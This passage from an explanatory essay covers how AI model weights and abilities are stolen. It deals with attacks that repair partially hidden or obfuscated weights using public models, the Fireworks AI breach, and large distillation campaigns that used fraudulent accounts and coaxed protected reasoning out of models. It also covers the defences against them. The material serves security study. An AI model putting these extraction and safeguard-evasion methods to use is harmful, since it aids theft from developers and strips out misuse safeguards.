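Hiding a fifth of the layers lowered the attacker's accuracy by about two percentage points on ResNet18. ShadowNet (second-to-last row), Sun and colleagues' system for disguising weights on a phone, gave almost no protection on average, because Li and colleagues could recover 95 per cent of the disguised weights by comparing them with the public model.

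The multiples depend on how many questions the attacker asks. With many more answers to learn from, an attacker without private weights could train a better copy, so the fragment would be worth less. But asking questions takes time and may attract attention, so a fragment that replaces most of them is still valuable.

Li and colleagues also measured how much a developer would have to hide before the exposed part stopped helping an attacker. For the four designs where the developer can choose the amount, the average was between 82 and 97 per cent of the model's calculations. The amount needed also varied unpredictably. Protecting a network called ResNet34 by hiding its largest weights meant running 5 per cent of the calculations in the TEE for one set of pictures, but 100 per cent for another. A developer could find the safe amount only by attacking its own model with each new set of data.

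A fragment can also reveal something about the training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was used in training. Random guessing is right half the time. An attacker with the unprotected model was right 1.37 times as often as random guessing on average, and the five designs reduced this only to between 1.16 and 1.36 times. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on patients' scans would have reason to worry about a stolen fragment even if nobody could turn it into a working model.

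### Separating the private part before training

The finding dates from October 2023, when the first version of the study appeared as *No Privacy Left Outside*. Li and colleagues blame the practice of fine-tuning a model before choosing which layers to hide. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so private information is already everywhere when the developer makes that choice.

The proposed remedy, TEESlice, reverses the order by separating the public and private parts of the model before training. The developer leaves the public model unchanged and attaches small extra layers, called slices, and only these learn from the private data. The developer then repeatedly deletes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1 per cent of the original model's. On the user's machine, the TEE runs the slices and the network's simple non-linear steps.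 The GPU holds and runs only the public layers, which the thief could already download.

Like ShadowNet, TEESlice also masks the data passing between the two. Before sending data h to a public layer g, the TEE adds a block of random numbers r. Because g only multiplies and adds, the TEE can remove the effect of r afterwards:

g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h).

On average, 3.44 per cent of the calculations had to run in the TEE. The stolen copies were 1.32 times as accurate as in the black-box case, though on ResNet18 they were less accurate than in that case, at 10.9 per cent. When Li and colleagues gave the attacker up to 30,000 labelled examples, they found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and hiding everything. A desktop computer ran the protected models 6 to 56 times as fast as it could run the originals entirely inside the TEE. The unprotected originals ran on its GPU 1.2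 to 12 times as fast as the protected models, depending on the network and the pictures.

The random numbers must be new each time, but calculating g(r) in advance takes about as much work as running the layer itself, so some systems prepare noise once and reuse it. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) attacked such systems in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. They recovered the secrets protecting one layer of Meta's LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes and showed that the attack also works on models with 405 billion weights.

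The evidence that TEESlice suits chatbots is thin. Most of the tests that Li and colleagues describe as covering large language models used vision transformers, which have a similar architecture but classify pictures. In these tests, the slices needed only about 0.09 per cent of the calculations. Li and colleagues also tested BART, a small text model, on three language tasks, and the attacker again did no better than in the black-box case.

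A more basic limit is that TEESlice protects only what a developer adds to a public model. That suits an app maker that has adapted someone else's network. A company that trained its own model from scratch has no public layers to leave outside, so it would have to put the whole model in the TEE, as *TZ-LLM* does on phones. *TZ-LLM* acknowledges that patterns in the system's activity could reveal the model's structure but are not expected to reveal its weights. Someone who learned only the structure could choose a suitable public model but would have no private weights to copy into it.

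### Scrambling a few weights

A developer can expose the whole model with a small number of weights scrambled, rather than hide part of it. Noise in a few well-chosen weights can ruin a network's accuracy, and a TEE can correct a few weights with little overhead.

A model that gives useless answers may still contain nearly everything it learned. The design that hid the largest 1 per cent of weights relies on the remaining weights giving useless answers, and Li and colleagues defeated it in most cases by replacing the missing weights with public ones and fine-tuning briefly. For one combination of model and image dataset, the repaired copy was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 90 per cent for the unprotected model and 19 per cent in the black-box case. On ResNet34, however, the attacker gained almost nothing from the repair with two of the four image datasets, and nobody could have predicted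 this from the model's performance beforehand.

Adding separate random noise to every weight would be much safer, but working out how much to subtract from the GPU's answer would then take the TEE as much work as running the layer itself. Designers therefore use noise with a simpler structure, such as a table that is almost entirely zeros, and combine it with reordering and rescaling.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that several recent designs are combinations of four such operations, and that one attack works against all of them. The TEE changes its secret numbers every few rounds so that an attacker cannot study one disguise for long, but each change gives the device's owner another view of the same weights, which the attack exploits. Suppose a design scrambles a different random 1 per cent of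 the weights each time. In three views, only about one weight in 3,400 would be scrambled more than once. For every other weight, the owner could take the value that appears in at least two views.

The real attack first uses the public model to undo the reordering. It then combines the views to remove most of the noise, and fine-tunes the result on a small amount of labelled data. Zhou and colleagues tested it on four models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, and obtained copies that closely matched the originals. They also proposed two new operations that mix rows and columns together. These brought the attacker down to the black-box level on average, but they had not adapted the attack to the new defence, and they do not claim that the defence is secure in general.

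### Models with no public relative

Attacks that fill in missing weights need a public model from which the private one was derived, and the leading closed models have none. A public model with the same architecture would not be enough, because separately trained networks arrange what they learn differently, and a layer from one will not work in the other without retraining. A few layers of a frontier model might therefore be worth very little to a thief, and an owner can reasonably assume so, at least while most of the model is missing.

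The assumption becomes weaker as the fragment grows. In 2024 Andrey Gromov and four colleagues deleted layers from open language models and repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning. They could remove up to half the layers of some models before scores on question-answering tests fell sharply. They chose the layers that changed the data least, which were mostly in the later part of the network. A thief whose copy lacks those layers could repair it in much the same way, without any public relative. A thief who lacks the first few layers would probably be much worse off, so the value of a fragment depends on which part is missing as well as how much.

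The thief could also train replacements for the missing layers. Each token would still have to pass through the whole network, so the compute per token would not be much lower than in training a model from scratch. Any saving would have to come from needing fewer tokens, since most of the layers are already trained. Nobody appears to have measured how many tokens a large model would need, so 90 per cent of a frontier model could be worth anything from slightly more than nothing to nearly as much as the whole.

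The related model also does not have to be public. Developers often make a new version of a model by training an earlier one further. Someone who had stolen the earlier version could use it to fill gaps in a partial copy of the new one, just as Li and colleagues used public models. An owner who relies on partial copies being useless therefore has to protect old versions for as long as the new ones matter.

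### The Fireworks AI breach

A real theft of incomplete weights came to light in November 2026. Fireworks AI, an American company, runs and trains open models for other businesses, so its customers' weights are in the partner setting. On 6 October it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data.

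In an update on 9 November, Fireworks revised its earlier statement and said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The update also disclosed a second intrusion, on 24 October. The attacker had reached Fireworks' development machines through another cloud provider and run an unauthorised program on them, which exposed more customer data.

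The meaning of "incomplete" is unclear. The Taiwanese report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) translates it with a word for something with parts missing, while the mainland Chinese report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) uses a word for something unfinished. If the models were unfinished, the thief may have a snapshot saved partway through training. Every weight would be present, and the model might already do most of what the customer wanted. If the thief copied only part of each file, the copy's value depends on what can fill the gaps.

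Public models probably can. Fireworks AI's *Own your specialized intelligence*, the company's home page, advertises a platform to "run, ensemble, and train open models", so the stolen weights are likely to have public relatives. Some customers may have used LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the public weights W unchanged and trains two much smaller tables, A and B. A layer's output is then

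y = Wx + BAx.

If a layer's LoRA matrices A and B are missing, the thief can set their product BA to zero, and that layer behaves as it does in the public model. The model would still work and would include part of the customer's training. A partial LoRA file can therefore still be useful, more like part of a film than part of a media key.

The stolen datasets could make repair even easier. Li and colleagues assumed that an attacker has fewer than 1 per cent as many labelled examples as the developer trained on. If the same customer lost both a partial model and its training data, the thief might be able to finish the training without querying the original model. Fireworks has not said publicly whether any customer lost both, which customers' models were involved, which public models they were based on, or how much of each the attacker obtained.

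The thief may also have had no interest in the weights. Fireworks linked the activity to a group that sells stolen access to language models, a practice known as LLMjacking. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites Google investigators who found that such groups mainly look for credentials that let them run models at somebody else's expense. Such a group can sell working credentials immediately, but it would have to repair a partial model and then find a buyer.

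## Copies made by training on a model's outputs

The attackers in Li and colleagues' experiments filled the gaps in a stolen model by training it on the original's answers. A rival can do something similar without stealing any weights, by collecting a model's answers in bulk and training its own model to produce similar ones. This method is called distillation. Encryption doesn't prevent it, because the provider has to send its customers readable answers. An egress limit does little to prevent it either. At six kilobytes each, three million answers a day come to 18 GB, a small part of the three terabytes of text that a service with 100 million daily users might send out.

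### From answers to a new model

AI companies distil their own models all the time to make smaller, cheaper versions. The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. A typical project goes like this:

1. The distiller collects prompts that call for the abilities it wants, such as fixing bugs or solving mathematics problems.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and records the replies.
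3. It throws out bad replies. If the teacher wrote a program, for instance, the distiller can run it and see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining replies, token by token.
5. It may then use reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts new tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The teacher can mark the student's work.

The fourth step works in much the same way as ordinary training. Suppose the teacher answered a prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. The student's error on that answer is

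L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher chose next, and the sum runs over the whole answer. If the student gives every one of the teacher's tokens a probability of one, L is zero. Training adjusts the student's weights to make L smaller. Those weights do not have to end up anywhere near the teacher's, and the two networks can differ in size and architecture.

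Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues named this method distillation in 2015. Their student model learned from the teacher model's scores for all the possible answers, but an outsider usually sees only the token the teacher picked. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the outsider gets at most 17 bits per token instead of 100,000 scores.

Reasoning traces, the working that recent models write out before they answer, make up for some of this loss. A trace can use thousands of tokens to show how to solve a mathematics problem whose answer may be a single number. Distillers therefore try hard to get the full traces, and Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep them private.

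### The analog hole

Film studios have a similar problem, known as the analog hole. A film has to leave the player as light and sound for anyone to watch it, so a camera and a microphone can capture it however good the encryption is. Supporters of the studios backed a bill, introduced in the US Congress in 2005, that would have made video recorders obey copy-control signals carried in analogue video, but it did not pass.

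OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes a similar case. The people behind the campaign manipulated the model into reproducing its protected reasoning in a form they could read. They "did not break our encryption" or get into a database. The parallel is not exact, because OpenAI had never meant to send that reasoning to anyone. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, this was a flaw that OpenAI has fixed. OpenAI cannot do the same for the final answers, because customers pay to receive them.

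Someone who records a film gets only a copy of that film, but someone who saves a million answers from a chatbot can use them to train a new model that answers questions nobody put to the original. This training, called distillation, may also give the new model abilities beyond the subjects covered in the saved answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes internal research in which distillation helped a new model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about either. Anthropic adds that Claude's safeguards against misuse do not carry over to the new model.

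A recording is also much easier to make. Anyone can point a camera at a screen, but a distiller needs a capable starting model, accelerators and engineers, and the quality of the copy depends on all three. While a recording is never better than the film, a student model can surpass its teacher because it can learn from several teachers and then continue training.

The owner's biggest advantage over a studio is that a distiller has to send prompts to the AI provider. The provider receives every prompt along with an account, a payment method and an internet address, whereas a studio cannot see a camera pointed at a television in somebody's living room. Any one prompt may look harmless, though. On 24 and 25 July 2026, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern of the campaign, an average of four per user. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026)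 gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Some harvesting has no such pattern, because the questions Anthropic receives come from real users asking for their own reasons. The Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries through which ordinary people used Claude. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct attacks.

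### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services, known as transfer stations, which run many accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans.

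Other American developers made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported that a single campaign against Gemini had used more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

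By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. It gave these totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
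| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one per account every 100 seconds. A programmer running automated agents could easily exceed that rate. MiniMax had set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's. Anthropic took this as a sign that the service was meant to collect training data.

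In the same month, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI took up the accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

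eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September, saying that they had no basis in fact or law and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The ministry is right about the technique, and Anthropic says much the same, but the dispute is about fake accounts, stolen payment details and broken terms of service.

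### Evidence about the teacher and the student

A provider has good evidence of what happens on its own servers. Anthropic linked the February campaigns to particular companies through internet addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure they used. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic occasionally saw the training too, as when SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity during the campaign, before MiniMax released the model it was training. OpenAI has published less evidence for its claim that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity. Johnson points out that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for this, and OpenAI itself was unsure whether all the activity was connected.

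Providers know much less about the resulting models. An exchange in a provider's logs is not necessarily a training example. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already harvested. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers the answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The counts can also be too low, because they leave out transcripts bought from third parties and any undetected campaigns.

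Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid advances of these laboratories "depend in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but it did not measure how much. It also has an interest in the answer, because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on advanced chips, which look less effective if Chinese laboratories are catching up on their own. The three agencies based their stronger claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but don't measure its benefit to them.

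Some of the dates in the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on material it had taken between late 2024 and mid-2025, and they listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Later versions of V3 might have been trained on their outputs, but R1 came out in January 2025 and could not have been.

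### How much ability distillation transfers

The clearest measurements come from developers who distilled models with permission. When DeepSeek released R1, it used 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own reasoning, to train smaller models from other companies. One of these, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition. R1, which is about twenty times as large, scored 79.8 per cent. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning instead of on R1's examples, it scored 47 per cent. Distillation therefore closed more than three quarters of the gap between 47 per cent and R1's score.

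Such data need not cost much. If each of 800,000 answers were 5,000 tokens long and the teacher's owner charged $25 per million tokens (the length and price are invented), the set would cost $100,000. The distiller also has to pay for training the student.

Much of the student's ability is already there before it trains on another model's outputs. Also in early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model of the same size on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Its score on the same competition rose from 27 to 50 per cent. A thousand examples can't teach a network much mathematics, so they probably taught it to make better use of what it had already learned. The result can be disappointing with a weaker student. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style but improved little on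 tasks the answers did not cover.

Anthropic has measured how much the reasoning traces add. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许), a Chinese news report, gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 402 problems (80.4 per cent), compared with 359 (71.8 per cent) when trained on summarised traces. Without the full traces, the student solved 43 fewer problems but still solved most of the set. The comparison does not measure the student's total gain from Claude, which depends on its score before the training.

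OpenAI found a similar difference in coding and defensive security work, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Students that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning. But a distiller may do much more reinforcement learning than that. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, showed that some defences appear to work when the student is tested straight after distillation but fail once it has had further training. Using only data that anyone can easily get from current services, they improved students' reasoning as much as more elaborate attacks that extract the full hidden traces. They concluded that a defence probably fails if it lets out enough for a distiller to reconstruct the reasoning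 approximately. Summaries may well let out that much. If so, how much a distiller loses by not having the exact traces depends mainly on how much extra training it can do.

None of these experiments shows how much of a Chinese laboratory's progress came from American models. Only the laboratory itself could test this directly, by training the same model with and without the harvested data. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, calls the benefits "very jagged", meaning that they are large where a laboratory lacks its own training process for an ability and smaller elsewhere. It also describes most distillation as routine data processing. The February figures support some scepticism about the benefit to DeepSeek in particular, because its 150,000 exchanges with Claude were less than a fifth of the number of examples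 it used to distil R1. The 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic counted over two weeks in July give less reason for scepticism.

The record of Chinese progress is also ambiguous. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, tracks the gap between the two countries' best models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up happened before the campaigns that the agencies describe had been running for long, and the gap widened while they continued. But earlier harvesting may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened further without distillation. SCSP warns that convergence does not establish causation, and that benchmark scores cannot separate Chinese engineering from ability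 copied from American models. Distillation has probably helped these laboratories considerably, especially with reasoning and coding, but the public evidence does not establish that it is the core of their progress.

### What the defences achieve and cost

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that new measures had cut the data that distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) bases this on "early evidence". The measures come in three layers, as 许 describes them:

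- Anthropic restricts access to reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can no longer edit the earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had often done to coax the reasoning out.
- Classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise extraction attempts, block suspicious requests. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September they have to pay for blocked requests.

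Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers has fallen 10 to 100 times. This headline figure doesn't measure how many ordinary answers distillers still collect, or how much worse their models have become. A company can also count only the extraction it recognises, so if distillers found a method it didn't detect, the drop would look larger than it was.

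Even a real cut of 99 per cent may leave distillers with enough exchanges to be useful. It would reduce Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1. The comparison is rough, because exchanges vary in length and value, but Anthropic's research found that distillers could gain a lot from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected.

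OpenAI reports a larger improvement on a narrower test. O'Shei writes that when OpenAI tried to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts, its success rate fell from 54.0 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. A low average success rate matters less if an attacker can find out which attempts work and repeat them. Anthropic saw one laboratory try more than 12,000 different techniques, nearly all without success, and then build a larger campaign on the few that worked. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, 24 of 12,000 techniques would still work. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* therefore describes detecting whole campaigns as well as protecting single requests.

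These defences also burden honest customers. Some developers had to change their software because of the new rules on editing conversations. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, 100 million legitimate requests would produce up to 100,000 mistaken refusals, and customers pay for those too. O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all, because customers pay for those tokens and the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing it.

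Distillers are paying customers, so a provider has a financial reason to tolerate them that a studio doesn't have with someone holding a camcorder. Anthropic gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who would have bought trillions of tokens. One company's protections can also send distillers to another. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's leading model, whose protections it judged weaker.

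### With the file secure

All these defences depend on the provider seeing the questions, which it does reliably only in the hosted setting. The hardware in Amazon's AI Factories should hide them from Anthropic, and Google cannot see what customers ask an air-gapped Gemini server. This privacy makes on-premises models attractive, but it would also let a customer with such a server distil the model unnoticed. If the server produced 5,000 tokens a second (an invented figure), it would take a little over nine days to generate 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each. The developer can still build limits into the sealed software, and it knows who the customer is, unlike the person behind a fake account. Nobody monitors the questions on a phone or laptop either, but few people would bother to distil a small model when they can copy the file.

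If anyone can query a model, guarding the file keeps the exact weights secret but does not stop rivals from acquiring a good part of what the model can do. Guarding it still makes a large difference, because a thief with the file would have the whole model at once, including abilities that the owner's safeguards keep out of the answers. Rivals who train on the model's outputs get only what their queries cover, need a capable model of their own to train, and can be detected while they collect the answers.

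Protecting the weights matters most when the owner does not sell access to the model's outputs. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. The intruders who reached Mythos Preview could have collected its outputs, but an outsider without such access would have to steal the weights. Once a model is on sale, keeping its weights secret protects much less of the owner's lead. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

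## How long a leak does damage

A film studio cannot recall a leaked film, just as an AI developer cannot recall leaked weights, although people who compare the two sometimes say that only the studio can recover. Deleting copies from websites does not remove those that people have already downloaded. Leaked software is just as hard to get back. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, then used a copyright request to remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations from the code-sharing site GitHub. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, one programmer had already used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and that version stayed available.

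Leaked weights can do damage for longer than a leaked film. A film makes most of its money soon after release, so a late leak costs the studio little. A model loses its commercial value more slowly. A thief can also use a stolen model to harm people other than its owner, and that harm may continue after the owner has stopped selling the model.

### The sales window

Sales of films and games are concentrated in the first weeks, so DRM can pay for itself even if pirates always break it eventually. In *Self-Protecting Digital Content*, Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2003) had "little optimism" that any complete copy-protection system would survive for the whole life of a successful media format. They recommended keeping losses from piracy low, as credit card companies do with fraud. Card companies relied on insecure magnetic stripes and still held fraud below 0.1 per cent of the money they handled.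 Kocher and colleagues wanted each new disc to carry its own security code, so that a studio could fix the flaws pirates had exploited on earlier discs. This would protect each new film for a time after its release, though films already cracked would stay cracked.

The best evidence of what such a period is worth comes from computer games. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games that used Denuvo, a DRM product for PC games, and came out on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Simply comparing cracked and uncracked games could mislead, because crackers might target the most popular games first. However, Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings explained why some games were cracked sooner than others, according to heise online's *Games*. TechSpot reports that he therefore treated the timing of each crack as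 random, which let him estimate the effect of the crack itself.

Few publishers reveal their sales, so Volckmann estimated them from the number of new reviews on Steam and, for single-player games, the average number of active players. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* reports an average loss of about 19 per cent of revenue in each week after a crack. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) puts the loss of total revenue at about 20 per cent if the crack comes in the release week, 5 per cent if it comes after six weeks, and almost nothing if it comes after twelve.

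If a crack takes 19 per cent of the revenue still to come, and a crack at six weeks costs 5 per cent of total revenue, then about a quarter of the revenue is still to come at six weeks. The remaining revenue therefore halves roughly every three weeks. By week 12 only a sixteenth would be left, and a crack then would cost the publisher about 1 per cent of the total.

News reports also give an average effect of 15 per cent across all the games and a median of 20 per cent, but they disagree about what was averaged. heise online describes it as the loss in the first twelve weeks, and TechSpot as the share of total revenue that Denuvo protected. The study cannot show how many customers refused to buy a game because it had Denuvo, since all 86 games had it. Volckmann suggested that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks. According to TechSpot, companies including Ubisoft, EA and Square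 Enix already remove it some months after launch.

A leak before release can be expensive for a film too. Technology Policy Institute's *The Expendables 3 Leak and the Financial Impact of Pre-Release Piracy* describes a study that added pre-release piracy to standard statistical models for predicting box office revenue. On average, a leak before release reduced a film's revenue by 19 per cent compared with piracy that began only afterwards. This figure measures the extra loss from early piracy, not the total loss from piracy. It depends on how well the models account for other differences between films that leaked early and films that did not, although the researchers got similar results from several methods.

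### A half-life for films and models

A simple formula describes this kind of decline. Suppose that a work's weekly earnings fall by half every h weeks. The share of its total earnings still to come at time t is then

remaining value = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the half-life. If a film has a half-life of two weeks and leaks in week 8, four half-lives have passed and 2⁻⁴, or about 6 per cent, of its value remains. If a model has a half-life of six months and leaks in month 2, only a third of a half-life has passed, and 79 per cent remains. Both half-lives are illustrative.

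The studio in this example would lose only part of the 6 per cent, because most people keep paying. If piracy took 19 per cent of the remaining sales, as it did with Denuvo games, the studio would lose about 1 per cent of the film's total earnings.

The formula also gives the value of delaying a leak. DRM that stays unbroken for eight weeks protects 94 per cent of the film's earnings. Keeping the weights secret for two months protects only 21 per cent of the model's value, and the developer would need to keep them secret for two years to protect 94 per cent.

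Films and models also lose value for different reasons. A film earns less each week because most people who wanted to see it already have. A model loses value because another model does the same work better or more cheaply, so its half-life depends on how fast the rest of the industry improves its models. If progress stopped, a stolen model would keep its value for as long as people wanted what it could do. The formula works better over months than over decades, since some old films still sell and few people will pay for an old language model.

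### How quickly models age

One way to estimate a model's half-life is to measure how long an equally good model takes to become free. Several groups have compared the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. The research organisation Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares hacking abilities using 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later result for hacking, and *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

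| Comparison | How far open models lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, early 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The shortest of these lags is probably an underestimate. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it had at least a 5 per cent chance of being better, given the uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew from four months to six. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The comparison also leaves out closed developers' unreleased models, which a thief may want most.

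When an equally good free model comes out, a stolen copy loses nearly all its value to somebody who only wants to use it, so the lag before that release is not a half-life. Benchmarks may miss things that customers care about, but the free models are now good enough for a lot of paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had pushed Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year.

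Prices give a more direct estimate, because a stolen model saves its user the cost of buying the same ability elsewhere. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls to between a fifth and a tenth of its former value each year. If the price falls by a factor of k each year, the half-life in months is

h = 12 × log 2 / log k,

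which gives 5.2 months for k = 5 and 3.6 months for k = 10. Epoch AI found faster declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, a half-life of just over two months. The steepest falls were recent when Epoch AI measured them, and it was unsure whether they would last.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports much slower declines, with half-lives of 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and 1.55 years for the middle class. The prices of the most expensive models showed no clear trend. These figures track the price of a class while the models in it improve, so they suggest that customers will keep paying well for the best model available, but they are a poor measure of what last year's best model is worth. A stolen file never improves, so the price of a fixed level of performance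 is a better guide to its value.

A half-life of two to five months therefore seems more realistic than six. A model that leaks two months after release would have between half and three quarters of its value left, compared with 6 per cent for the film. A leaked model keeps its value longer than a leaked film, but it still loses most of its commercial value within a year or so. GPT-4 is an extreme example. It scored 126 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023, and DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone could download, scored 133 in December 2024. A stolen copy of GPT-4 would therefore have been worse than a free model after 21 months at most.

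Slowing a thief down is more useful because a model loses value as it ages. In the earlier example of a 3.6 TB model leaving at 10 GB a day, the uncompressed file took 360 days to extract. If the model's value halved every six months, the copy would be worth about a quarter of its original value when complete. With 16-fold compression, the theft would take 22.5 days and the copy would keep about 92 per cent of its value, before counting any damage from the compression.

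Developers could also keep a new model on their own servers for some months before sending it to partners with weaker security, much as studios show films in cinemas before selling home copies. By then a leak would do less damage, though customers who need the model on their own premises would have to wait. Secrecy has even less commercial value for models on phones and laptops. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the best models within a year.

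These figures may understate how long a rival developer benefits from a theft. The developer could distil the stolen model into its next one and so keep some of the benefit after the stolen model is out of date. A pirated film gives a rival studio no comparable help with its next film.

### Misuse after a leak

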